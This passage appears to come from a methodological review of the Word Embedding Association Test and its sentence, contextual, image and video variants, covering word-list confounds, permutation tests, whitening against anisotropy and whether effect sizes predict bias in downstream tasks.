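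On GloVe, WEAT's robustness scores were 0.95 for lists of male and female words, 0.79 for European-American and African-American names, and 0.70 for Christian and Islamic terms. On WEAT's scale from −2 to 2, a score of 0.70 means that the highest and lowest values were on average 1.2 apart, which is enough to turn a small effect into a large one. Varying the attribute words gave scores of 0.95 to 0.98, but those lists were far longer than usual, with 290 professions or 6,484 positive and negative words. Every run also ends with the same full lists, so the curves have to meet there, and the method can't show how much a completely new list would change the result.

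Spliethöver and Wachsmuth also checked whether WEAT could distinguish GloVe from Numberbatch, an embedding whose developers had tried to remove its biases. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the maximum difference, WEAT scored between 0.54 and 0.61. Either the test separates the two models poorly or the models differ less than expected, and the study doesn't show which.

### Translated lists and grammatical gender

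Translation can add a confound. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined a Spanish version of WEAT that earlier researchers had translated literally from English. In the test of science and arts words against male and female terms, almost all the nouns on both lists were grammatically feminine, including "ciencia" (science), "geometría" (geometry), "escultura" (sculpture) and "novela" (novel). Embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together. A noun can therefore be close to female terms because of its grammar, and if one list has more masculine nouns than the other, the difference can look like a stereotype.

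Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues balanced the lists, often by replacing nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific), and including both. They also found problems unrelated to grammar. The translators had kept names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and sounds upper-class there, and had translated "firearms" as "arma de fuego", a three-word phrase with no vector of its own in a word embedding.

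Native speakers are useful for translating word lists because they notice when a word is odd, ambiguous or missing a gendered form. Mukherjee and colleagues make a weaker argument for human translation. They found that translations by native speakers more often gave larger effect sizes than machine translations, and took this as a sign that human translations capture bias more fully. In their German example, though, a gender result was significant with Google Translate but not with human translations that included gendered forms and words specific to German. A larger effect size also isn't evidence of a better list, since a frequency gap or an imbalance in grammatical gender can produce one.

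### Lists borrowed from psychology

Defenders of WEAT can answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that most of its lists came from published IATs, so Caliskan and colleagues couldn't search for words that gave the result they wanted. The contrived comparisons of "door" and "curtain" show that an unscrupulous tester could choose words this way, but they aren't evidence that the 2017 study did. Psychologists had also shown that people respond to these words as examples of the intended categories. Using the same lists also makes studies easier to compare.

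Reusing word lists from psychology is a good defence against cherry-picking, but it doesn't help with confounds. Psychologists chose the words for tests on people and had no reason to match their frequencies in a web crawl. Van Loon and colleagues used the 2017 lists and still got scores that depended on name frequency. A list that works for American participants may also fail in another language, as "Amy" did in Spanish.

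An auditor who uses published lists still has to decide which of the several lists of names and pleasant words to use, whether to combine them, and what to do about words without a vector. An established list is a sensible starting point, but it needs the same checks as a new one.

### A procedure for choosing and checking lists

1. Match frequencies. Compare the frequencies of the words in A with those in B, and of the words in X with those in Y, preferably in the text that trained the model. If the counts aren't available, frequency ranks can serve instead. Valentini and colleagues recommend attribute sets with similar average frequencies, and acknowledge that balancing every word at once is difficult. In a study of many corpora, a list that matches in one may not match in another, so the analysis should also control for relative frequency, as van Loon and colleagues did.

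2. Fix the lists before looking at any cosines. Write down the source of each list, the form of each word (singular or plural, capitalised or not) and the rule for dropping words. In a language with grammatical gender, balance the forms and ask native speakers to check them. If a list has to change later, report the results for both versions.

3. Add neutral control sets. Some studies compare a word's score with those of the whole vocabulary. *Sexism in the Judiciary* (2021), for instance, used the 20,000 most frequent words as a baseline and counted a bias as significant only if it was at least one standard deviation above their mean. For a WEAT, a closer comparison is to draw many pairs of neutral target sets with the same frequencies as X and Y and run the same test on them. If the names give an effect size of 1.4 but neutral words often give 1.2, frequency may explain much of the result.

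4. Resample the words and report the spread. Draw a random half of each of the four lists, recompute the raw difference and the effect size, and repeat this about a thousand times. Random halves are convenient because the raw difference varies between them about as much as it would between new lists of the original length, provided that the words are a fair sample of those the auditor could have chosen. Report the range that contains the middle 90% of the results and the share of them that reverse the sign.

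## Contextual and image models

Checks on word lists assume that each word has one vector, as it does in GloVe and word2vec. Later language models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, using the words around it. "Bill" gets one vector in "Bill called his mother" and another in "the bill was overdue". These contextual embeddings remove some of the ambiguity in word lists, but an auditor has to choose sentences as well as words. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of bias tests, describes attempts to adapt WEAT to these models as the broadest line of research in the area. The adaptations differ in what they sample, so a p-value means something different in each.

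### Template sentences

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) of May and colleagues inserts each word into several short templates, producing sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here.", and runs WEAT on the sentence vectors. The templates add as little meaning as possible, so the result should reflect the inserted word. The permutation test shuffles sentences instead of words.

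The table shows some of the results for three models. CBoW here means averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. GPT and BERT are contextual models from 2018. One asterisk marks a result significant at the 1% level, and two asterisks mark a result that stays significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Test | Items | CBoW | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | Words | 1.50** | 0.20 | 0.22 |
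| | Templates | 1.56** | 0.81** | 0.62** |
| Male / female names, career | Words | 1.81* | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Templates | 1.74** | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Male / female names, competence | Words | 1.62* | −0.28 | −0.81 |
| | Templates | 0.79** | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| | Engineer sentences | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1.17* |

In the CBoW column, the career effect is slightly smaller with templates than with single words, yet only the template version remains significant after the correction. The templates gave the test more items to shuffle but no more information about the names, because a CBoW sentence vector is just an average of the name's vector and the vectors for words like "this" and "is". If each of sixteen names appears in six templates, the test has 96 items, and the effect size needed for one-sided significance at the 5% level falls from about 0.82 to 0.34. For mathematics and arts, the CBoW p-value dropped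 from 0.016 with words to 0.00001 with templates.

Six sentences about Katie are not six independent observations, so these p-values are too low. An auditor can fix this by shuffling the words while keeping each word's sentences together. The p-value then refers to the choice of names, as in the original WEAT.

The engineer sentences test whether context affects the measured association. They describe each person as an engineer, and the attribute sentences have the form "The engineer is competent." BERT's effect size is −0.81 for single words, 0.39 for the neutral templates and 1.17 for the engineer sentences, so no single value is the model's association between gender and competence.

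May and colleagues found other patterns that made them doubt the test. Three of the 2017 tests compare European-American and African-American names on pleasantness, using different word lists. For ELMo, another early contextual model, the one-sided p-values with templates were 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The first and last are strong results in opposite directions. May and colleagues infer that ELMo gives quite different vectors to words with similar meanings, so a list of such words doesn't represent a single concept. They suggest the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

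*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports erratic SEAT results when templates include more context. It cites as further evidence against SEAT that a debiased BERT showed no significant bias on four of six tests. That argument is weak because successful debiasing would produce the same result.

Papers also differ in which sentences they shuffle. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022), the targets are occupations and the attributes are words such as "he" and "she", but the paper shuffles the attribute sentences and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. As in a WEAT, this choice changes the standard deviation and the p-value but not the raw difference, so two papers can report different SEAT results for identical vectors.

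### Sampling real contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replace templates with sentences that people wrote. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) collects sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. It picks one random sentence for each word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and computes an ordinary WEAT effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times. Even with five words in each of the four sets and only two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million.

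CEAT combines the results with a random-effects model, a method from meta-analysis for studies whose true effects differ:

combined effect size = Σ vᵢ ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²between)

ESᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is its estimated variance, and σ²between is the variance of the true effects across draws. Suppose two draws have effect sizes of 1.4 and 0.2, with variances of 0.10 and 0.20, and σ²between is 0.30. The weights, 1/(Vᵢ + σ²between), are 2.5 and 2.0, so the combined value is (3.5 + 0.4)/4.5 = 0.87, compared with a plain average of 0.80. When the true effect varies a lot across contexts, σ²between is much larger than the Vᵢ, so the weights are nearly equal and the combined value is close to the plain average.

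The combined value is therefore the average effect size over random Reddit contexts. Effect sizes can differ greatly between contexts, so the distribution of the 10,000 values is more informative than their average. An auditor should report at least the range of the middle 90% of values and the share whose sign is opposite to that of the average.

The p-value of the combined value is much less useful. It tests whether the average over contexts is zero, and the standard formula gives a standard error of 1/√(Σ vᵢ). If each weight vᵢ is about 2, then 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.007, and any combined value beyond ±0.014 is significant at the 5% level. Guo and Caliskan report that the combined values were significant in all their tests, as expected with so many draws. The formula treats the draws as independent studies, but they all use the same few words, so more draws can't show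 whether other names would give the same result.

Guo and Caliskan found the largest effects in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They note that the more a model's vectors depend on context, the smaller its effects were. Part of this pattern could come from the formula. Suppose two groups of names differ by 0.02 in their average association scores, names within a group vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each name's score varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one sentence per name, the effect size is

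0.02 / √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.82

where the last term is half the raw difference, squared. If each name's score is an average over twenty sentences, the effect size is 1.35. A model that responds more to context gets a smaller CEAT value even when the average association is the same.

Averaging is the other common approach. Ono and colleagues take up to 20 Wikipedia sentences for each word, average the vectors of the pieces into which the model splits the word, and then average over the sentences. Each word again has one vector, and the p-value again refers to the division of the words into two groups. They chose 20 because earlier researchers had found similar bias results with 20, 50 and 100 contexts. Averaging hides associations that are present in only some kinds of sentence.

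### Images and videos

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) applies the WEAT formulas to image vectors. Its Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) uses pictures from published IATs where these exist. For other concepts, Steed and Caliskan searched for the words in the original test and collected about five images per word, preferring isolated objects or people on plain backgrounds. "Pleasant" has no obvious picture, so they used images of things that people had rated as pleasant and easy to imagine, such as a rainbow.

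They tested two models trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images. Of 15 tests based on human IATs, eight gave a significant result in at least one model. The two models' results often differed. For flowers and insects, the effect size was 1.69 in SimCLRv2 and 0.34 in iGPT. For light and dark skin, it was −0.19 in SimCLRv2 and 1.26 in iGPT. The skin-tone test used only seven images per group.

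The permutation test shuffles target images, so the p-value applies to the particular images used. Steed and Caliskan say that a positive result shows an association only between the sampled images, and extends to the social categories only if the images represent them well. They also checked for false positives by randomly dividing all the flower, insect, pleasant and unpleasant images 1,000 times. About 10.3% of these tests gave p-values below 0.1 and 1.2% below 0.01, close to the intended rates of 10% and 1%.

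iEAT shares a problem with SEAT that this check doesn't cover. The forty images of men came from eight search terms such as "father" and "boy", and five pictures of boys probably resemble one another more than five random pictures of men do. The random divisions split up these clusters, while the real test keeps them together. Shuffling whole search terms instead of individual images would be safer.

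Brightness can distort an image test much as word frequency distorts a WEAT. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) found apparent biases in the early layers of image models, before the models had formed any concepts. Many of these biases, including those for skin tone and weight, were connected to features such as pixel brightness. The average effect size also fell as image resolution rose. An auditor should match the two sets of images on brightness and background, and use the same resolution for all of them.

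Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they were all tested on the same images. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) ran 39 iEAT tests on a range of self-supervised image models (models trained without human labels), using the images that Steed and Caliskan published. An oddity in a set of six photographs could therefore affect the results for every model.

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, generated 30 five-second clips for each target and attribute set. Their Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) takes 20 frames from each clip, computes a vector for each frame with CLIP, a separate image model, and averages the vectors. Videos of European Americans were closer to pleasant videos than videos of African Americans were (effect size 1.13), and videos of women were closer than videos of men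 (1.07).

The permutation test shuffles videos. When all 30 videos in a set come from one prompt, such as a request for a woman's face on a grey background, the p-value reflects random variation among Sora's outputs for that prompt. It does not show what another prompt would produce. The comparison of African-American and European-American women gave an effect size of 0.24 and a p-value of 0.351. A two-sided test with 30 videos per set would give this p-value, although the paper describes a one-sided test.

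VEAT also has two possible sources of bias, because Sora makes the videos and CLIP measures them. If CLIP placed Black faces closer to unpleasant images, the effect size would be positive even if Sora portrayed everybody alike. Sun and colleagues found that VEAT scores for ten categories of images correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings of pleasantness, and that the direction of the scores matched human judgements for occupations and awards with significant biases. This shows that CLIP recognises pleasant scenes and visible demographic traits, but not that it represents the faces without bias. Running the same test on comparable real footage of both groups would help to separate the two sources.

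The sign of the score matters when an auditor evaluates a remedy. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against bias to the prompts for 17 occupations and 7 awards, and the associations in the videos shifted towards marginalised groups regardless of their initial direction. Sora already associated janitors and postal workers with Black people, so the instruction strengthened both associations.

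### How anisotropy distorts an effect size

All these tests rely on cosine similarity, which works poorly when a model's vectors point in similar directions. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.997 between random GPT-2 vectors, so nearly any two items look almost identical.

A small example shows what this does to a WEAT. Suppose each vector has three numbers, with "John" at (10, 2, 1), "Amy" at (10, −2, −1), "office" at (10, −2, 1) and "wedding" at (10, 2, −1). The third number is positive for career and negative for family, while the second has nothing to do with either. Then

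cos(John, office) = (100 − 4 + 1)/105 = 0.924

cos(John, wedding) = (100 + 4 − 1)/105 = 0.981

Amy's values are the reverse. WEAT would link John with weddings and Amy with offices, although the third number indicates the opposite.

The first number makes all the cosines high, but it doesn't cause the reversal. Without it, John's cosines would be −0.6 and 0.6, and every association score would be 21 times as large, but the effect size would be the same. Crowding that affects all words equally shrinks the raw difference without changing the effect size.

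The reversal comes from the second number, which varies more than the third and so dominates the cosines. A dominant direction can inflate an effect size if it separates the groups the same way the association does, or reverse it if it separates them the other way. It can also shrink the effect size by scattering the scores within each group. An auditor therefore can't tell which way a particular result is wrong from the average cosine between random vectors, which ML-EAT uses to flag unreliable models.

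### Whitening

Ono and colleagues try to remove the distortion with zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) whitening, which gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. The procedure has five steps.

1. Take up to 100,000 reference items from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compute their vectors. The items are single words for GloVe and word2vec, and sentences for the other models.
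2. Compute the mean vector μ and subtract it from every vector.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and Λ holds the variance along each.
4. Divide each vector's component along each direction by the square root of that variance. The full formula is z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ). Ono and colleagues first add 0.001 to each variance so that directions with almost no variance don't blow up.
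5. Run WEAT on the new vectors.

In the small example, step 2 removes the first number. If the standard deviation across the vocabulary is 4 for the second number and 1 for the third, step 4 turns "John" into (0, 0.5, 1) and "office" into (0, −0.5, 1). The cosine of "John" is now 0.6 with "office" and −0.6 with "wedding", so the association has changed sign.

Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it changes the vectors least of all the whitening methods. The choice does not affect a WEAT, because the methods differ only by a rotation or reflection of the whole space, which leaves the cosines unchanged.

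They ran the ten 2017 tests on seven models, before and after whitening. The two SimCSE models are BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that spreads out their vectors. WordSim-353 compares cosine similarities with human ratings for pairs of words, and STS-B does the same for pairs of sentences. The values shown are rank correlations, so higher is better.

| Model | Mean cosine | WordSim-353 | STS-B | Lost significance | Gained significance |
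|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 → 0.040 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 0.560 → 0.599 | 1 | 0 |
| word2vec | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 | 3 | 0 |
| BERT | 0.821 → 0.002 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 | 3 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 → 0.001 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 → 0.001 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 | 2 | 3 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 → 0.001 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.840 → 0.786 | 1 | 3 |
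| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 → 0.001 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 | 2 | 1 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. In total, 29 results changed substantially, meaning that they gained or lost significance or their effect size moved by more than 0.5. Eight of the 12 losses were in the three tests of European-American and African-American names. In one of these tests, GloVe's effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Four of the 10 gains were in the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons.

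The largest reversal was GPT-2's result for instruments and weapons, which went from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues count it as a gain because the original result had a p-value of 0.9993 in their one-sided test. Both results would have been significant in a two-sided test, but in opposite directions.

Two of the race tests use the same names with different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In GloVe, both tests give 1.32 before whitening and 0.81 after, and in word2vec both give 1.31 and 0.78. These matches suggest that the runs on these two models used the same word list for both tests. If so, the 70 results include two duplicates.

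### Whether the whitened value is truer

Whitening raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human similarity ratings on WordSim-353 from 0.263 to 0.620. This is evidence for the method, whereas the fall in the average cosine is not, because whitening produces that fall by construction. The low initial correlation also means that GPT-2's original cosines contained little usable information about meaning, so we should put little trust in an effect size computed from them, even if its p-value is low.

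Whitening also improves some models' results on tests with a known answer. Nearly everybody finds musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, and a model trained on human text should reflect this. After whitening, the effect size rose from 0.34 to 1.11 in BERT and from 0.11 to 0.81 in RoBERTa, and it changed sign in GPT-2. But in SimCSE-RoBERTa it fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Ono and colleagues interpret the missing associations in the other models' original vectors as a geometric distortion, and by the same reasoning whitening damaged SimCSE-RoBERTa's vectors.

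The case for whitening is also weak for word2vec. Its vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, which slightly lowered its scores on WordSim-353 and STS-B. After whitening, three of its ten WEAT results were no longer significant, and the effect size for mathematics and arts fell from 0.97 to 0.09, but the benchmark scores give no reason to think 0.09 is the better estimate.

Whitening shrinks directions with high variance, whether or not they are distortions. In the small example, the new sign is right only because the second number has nothing to do with careers. If that number had represented a real difference in how people write about John and Amy, whitening would have removed part of the association the auditor wanted to measure. Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise. Four of the seven models did clearly worse on STS-B after whitening.

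The result may also depend on the reference text. Ono and colleagues used only WikiText-103 and acknowledge that another corpus could give a different transformation. They also did not vary the constant of 0.001, which has more influence when a model's vectors have small variances. For the five contextual models, they estimated the transformation from sentences but applied it to averaged word vectors, which may be spread out differently.

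Nobody has explained the direction of the shifts. Ono and colleagues suggest it depends on how the target words lie relative to the dominant directions, but say the mechanism is unclear. The severity of the crowding doesn't predict the number of changes, since RoBERTa had one and word2vec had three. Word frequency may explain the drops in the race tests. An auditor could test this by matching the names on frequency and checking whether whitening still lowers the effect size.

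The whitened value is probably better for GPT-2, but there is no good reason to prefer it for word2vec or SimCSE-RoBERTa. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both values, and an auditor should also report the model's results on the similarity benchmarks and the two known-answer tests. If the two values disagree and these results don't show which is better, the auditor should report the finding as unresolved.

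### Larger language models

All the contextual models in these WEAT comparisons date from 2021 or earlier and are tiny by current standards. Ono and colleagues leave open whether whitening has similar effects in other models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, studied four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They considered cosine similarity unreliable because of anisotropy, so they scored words by projection instead. They trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the 2017 lists, which gave them a direction from unpleasant to pleasant. A word's score is the inner product of its vector with that direction.

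They checked the scores against human ratings of pleasantness, which any auditor could also do. The correlations depended heavily on which piece of a word supplied the vector. They ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 with the last piece but only from 0.37 to 0.71 with the first, probably because these models process text from left to right, so the first piece's vector contains no information about the rest of the word.

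The final measure still has the form of a WEAT effect size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a person by twelve traits, such as race, age and weight, and take the vector of the word "person" at the end of the description. For each trait, they divide the difference between the two groups' mean scores by the standard deviation over all the descriptions. That standard deviation also reflects the other eleven traits, so the effect size for race is smaller if scores vary strongly with weight. If every combination of traits occurs equally often and all twelve matter equally, no effect size can exceed 0.58.

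## Whether the effect size predicts bias in applications

Researchers often judge a method for removing bias from embeddings by how much it lowers the WEAT effect size. This makes sense only if systems that use the altered embeddings also become less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, and knew of no research that had confirmed this link.

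The debate that followed often runs three questions together:

- Does the effect size rank models correctly, so that a model with a higher value produces more biased results in use?
- Does lowering a model's effect size reduce the bias of systems built on it?
- Does a large effect size in one model show that a system built on it causes harm?

An effect size can predict bias in one sense but not in another. Altering an embedding might reduce both its effect size and the bias of the system that uses it, even if two unrelated embeddings with the same effect size produced systems with very different levels of bias. Effect sizes could also rank ten models correctly by bias without showing whether any of them does harm.

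### Gaps in precision and recall

Each question requires a measure of bias in a task, and the studies of word embeddings use gaps in precision and recall. For a filter that flags hateful tweets, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that are flagged.

Suppose a test set contains 100 hateful tweets about men and 100 about women. The filter flags 90 tweets about men, 72 of them correctly, and 100 tweets about women, 60 of them correctly. Then

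precision = 72/90 = 0.80 for men and 60/100 = 0.60 for women, a gap of 0.20

recall = 72/100 = 0.72 for men and 60/100 = 0.60 for women, a gap of 0.12

Low precision means the filter blocks harmless posts, and low recall means it lets abuse through. Some studies also report F1, which combines the two into one number. Other systems need other measures, such as the share of applicants a hiring system selects from each group.

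### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, computed WEAT effect sizes, and then trained systems that used the vectors without changing them. (fastText builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so "childish" shares some of its vector with "child".) They then altered the embeddings and repeated the measurements. They did this in two ways:

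- They removed sentences from the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, and deleting sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. They removed less than 5% of the text.
- They moved the vectors after training with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart.

They tested English coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a benchmark that pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions that swap the pronoun. The gap is the difference in performance between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and those that contradict them. They also tested hate-speech detection in English and Spanish tweets.

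The effect size and the gap did not always rise together across the 32 combinations of task, type of bias, word list, embedding method and gap, as they would if WEAT reliably predicted bias in applications. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive, for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with moved vectors and negative with removed sentences | Same pattern, but stronger |
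| Spanish hate speech, women | None | Moderate negative, for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision, in some conditions only | Positive for recall, with removed sentences only |

The unaltered embeddings also gave inconsistent results. On English tweets, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. The word2vec system, trained on the same tweets, had precision 4 points higher for hate speech against women.

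Some of the correlations in the table may be due to chance. The Spanish experiments had fewer data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the positive correlation for migrants is probably noise. The negative correlations therefore aren't good evidence that lowering the effect size makes a system worse. Their main finding is that no positive relationship held across settings, and they conclude that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias.

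### The reply that the tests measured different stereotypes

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the clearest relationship in coreference, because they thought WinoBias matched the WEAT lists as closely as possible. Katô and Miyao (2024) disputed this match in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. One WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias tests stereotypes about jobs such as physician and secretary. Even the career list consists mostly of words like "salary" and "office". An embedding could link mathematics with men without linking "physician" with men, so a weak correlation might only show that the two tests measure different things.

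Katô and Miyao therefore took the WEAT words from the benchmark. The target sets were the benchmark's stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute sets were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For each embedding method, they compared 45 embeddings: the original, 20 trained on text with some sentences removed, and 24 with vectors moved by Attract-Repel.

With the benchmark's words, the rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the coreference gap were 0.83 to 0.91. With the standard WEAT gender lists, they were −0.22 to 0.11, and none was significant. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the embedding with the higher effect size also has the larger gap in 82% to 87% of pairs of embeddings when the benchmark's words are used. With the standard lists, this happens in 43% to 54% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

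The results for hate speech were different. Katô and Miyao picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, of tweets about men and women, and of tweets in African-American and white-sounding English. Even with these matched words, the correlations for gender and race ranged only from −0.23 to 0.33. Only one of the twelve had a p-value below 0.05, and at 0.021 it would not be significant after correcting for twelve tests.

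The directions of these weak correlations are more informative than their size. If an embedding links African-American English more closely with hateful words, the filter should flag more tweets in that dialect, both harmless ones, which lowers precision, and hateful ones, which raises recall. Katô and Miyao worked out the expected direction for each gap this way. They say the results don't match their expectations well, but with matched words all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the expected sign. The eight aren't independent, because precision and recall come from the same systems, so this is only a hint of a weak relationship. F1 can hide an effect because a fall in precision and a rise in recall partly cancel out.

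Katô and Miyao suggest that the two tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to one of two jobs, which is close to what the matched WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the filter has to use the rest of the sentence.

### Two changes at once

Katô and Miyao interpret the contrast between the matched words and the standard lists as evidence that the two measures must test the same bias. But when they changed the words used to measure the embeddings, they also changed the words used to alter them. The table shows the correlations with the coreference gap for the combinations they reported.

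| | Measured with WinoBias words | Measured with standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Altered with WinoBias words and similar words | 0.83 to 0.91 | Not reported |
| Altered with WEAT words and similar words | Not reported | −0.22 to 0.11 |

In the top row, the alterations moved job words directly towards or away from words like "he" and "she". This changed both the matched effect size, by design, and the vectors the coreference system uses to decide whom "he" refers to. In the bottom row, the alterations targeted words such as "algebra" and "wedding". If the job words hardly moved, the coreference gap would have varied mostly by chance, and no effect size could have predicted it, whichever words were used to measure it.

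The low correlations might therefore come from the alterations rather than the standard lists. Testing the two missing combinations would help settle this. Katô and Miyao had already trained coreference systems on both groups of embeddings, so they would have needed only new WEAT calculations.

Their experiment shows that changing the association between jobs and gendered pronouns changes the coreference gap. This is good evidence that lowering an effect size can reduce bias in a closely related task. It is weaker evidence about ranking embeddings, because all 45 are versions of one original and some of the alterations were extreme. The strongest removed every sentence that fitted the stereotype, or every sentence that contradicted it.

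A wider range of effect sizes raises their correlation with bias in applications. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across the altered embeddings, but the effect sizes of ordinary embeddings have only a quarter of the standard deviation. If the trend and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation among ordinary embeddings would be about 0.46.

Katô and Miyao also warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT. An F1 gap of about 0.1 remained even when the WEAT value was 0. A coreference system picks up bias from its own training text as well as from the vectors. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, note that the usual training set for this task has more male than female pronouns and more often refers to men by their profession.

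### Comparing pretrained language models

Most auditors choose between existing models rather than between altered versions of the same model. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 contextual language models on several kinds of bias. They found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between the measures, noise in the test data and differences in how the task systems were set up.

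Katô and Miyao object that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so the sample lacked the variety needed to detect a relationship. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether lowering the score reduces harm. For ranking, unaltered models are the right sample, because those are what an auditor has to compare. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship.

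Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested only five models, four versions of BERT plus RoBERTa. They trained each to predict people's occupations from the short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, then compared several intrinsic measures with the gap in recall between men and women. One WEAT variant, which uses the vector of the target word instead of the whole sentence, correlated strongly with the gap, while other measures correlated less.

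With five models, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of measures compared. Most of the correlations were also negative, which is puzzling. Delobelle and colleagues say this is expected because the recall gap is larger when there is more bias, but that would make sense only for measures whose scores fall as bias rises, and the size of a WEAT effect is supposed to rise. They recommend the variant for its strong correlation, but also conclude that current measures do not correlate with unfair treatment in applications.

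Another of their experiments suggests why the correlations are unstable. They drew 20 random sets of ten stereotypically male jobs and 20 of ten stereotypically female jobs, and scored them with different sentence templates. If the templates added no meaning, the sets should rank in about the same order under every template. But many correlations between templates' scores were very weak, and some were negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, yet their scores had a slight negative correlation. Scores were more stable across templates when they were computed from the target word's vector.

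A test that gives inconsistent results can't predict anything else well. In theory, if two versions of a test correlate at 0.25 with each other, neither can correlate above 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with any other measure. A weak correlation between an effect size and harm may therefore be due to noise in the test, even if the model's associations do influence its behaviour. Either way, an auditor who has only the noisy test can't predict harm well.

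### Reducing bias in the task and checking the score

Orgad and colleagues reversed the experiment by reducing bias in the task and checking whether intrinsic measures also fell. They trained RoBERTa for occupation prediction and coreference on either the original data or data changed to reduce gender bias. For example, they dropped biographies to balance the number of men and women in each occupation, or added copies of sentences with male and female words swapped.

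They computed two intrinsic measures. One was CEAT, the version of WEAT that averages over many natural contexts. The other was a probe, a classifier trained to predict gender from the model's vectors. The more easily the probe can predict gender, the more gender information the vectors contain.

The table shows how much of the variation in some task gaps each measure explained. Sufficiency is how much the true occupations of men and women differ when the system predicts the same occupation for both.

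| Task and gap | CEAT | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 gap | 25% | 82% |
| Coreference, recall gap | 30% | 82% |
| Occupation, recall gap | 2% | 5% |
| Occupation, sufficiency gap | 4% | 20% |

In the occupation task, training on balanced data reduced the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in recall from 0.76 to 0.32, but CEAT stayed at 0.22. In coreference, swapping gendered words reduced both the F1 gap, from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and CEAT, from 0.35 to 0.27. Replacing names with neutral labels also lowered CEAT, to 0.31, but did not make the system fairer. The F1 gap rose slightly, to 7.3 points, though the rise was not significant.

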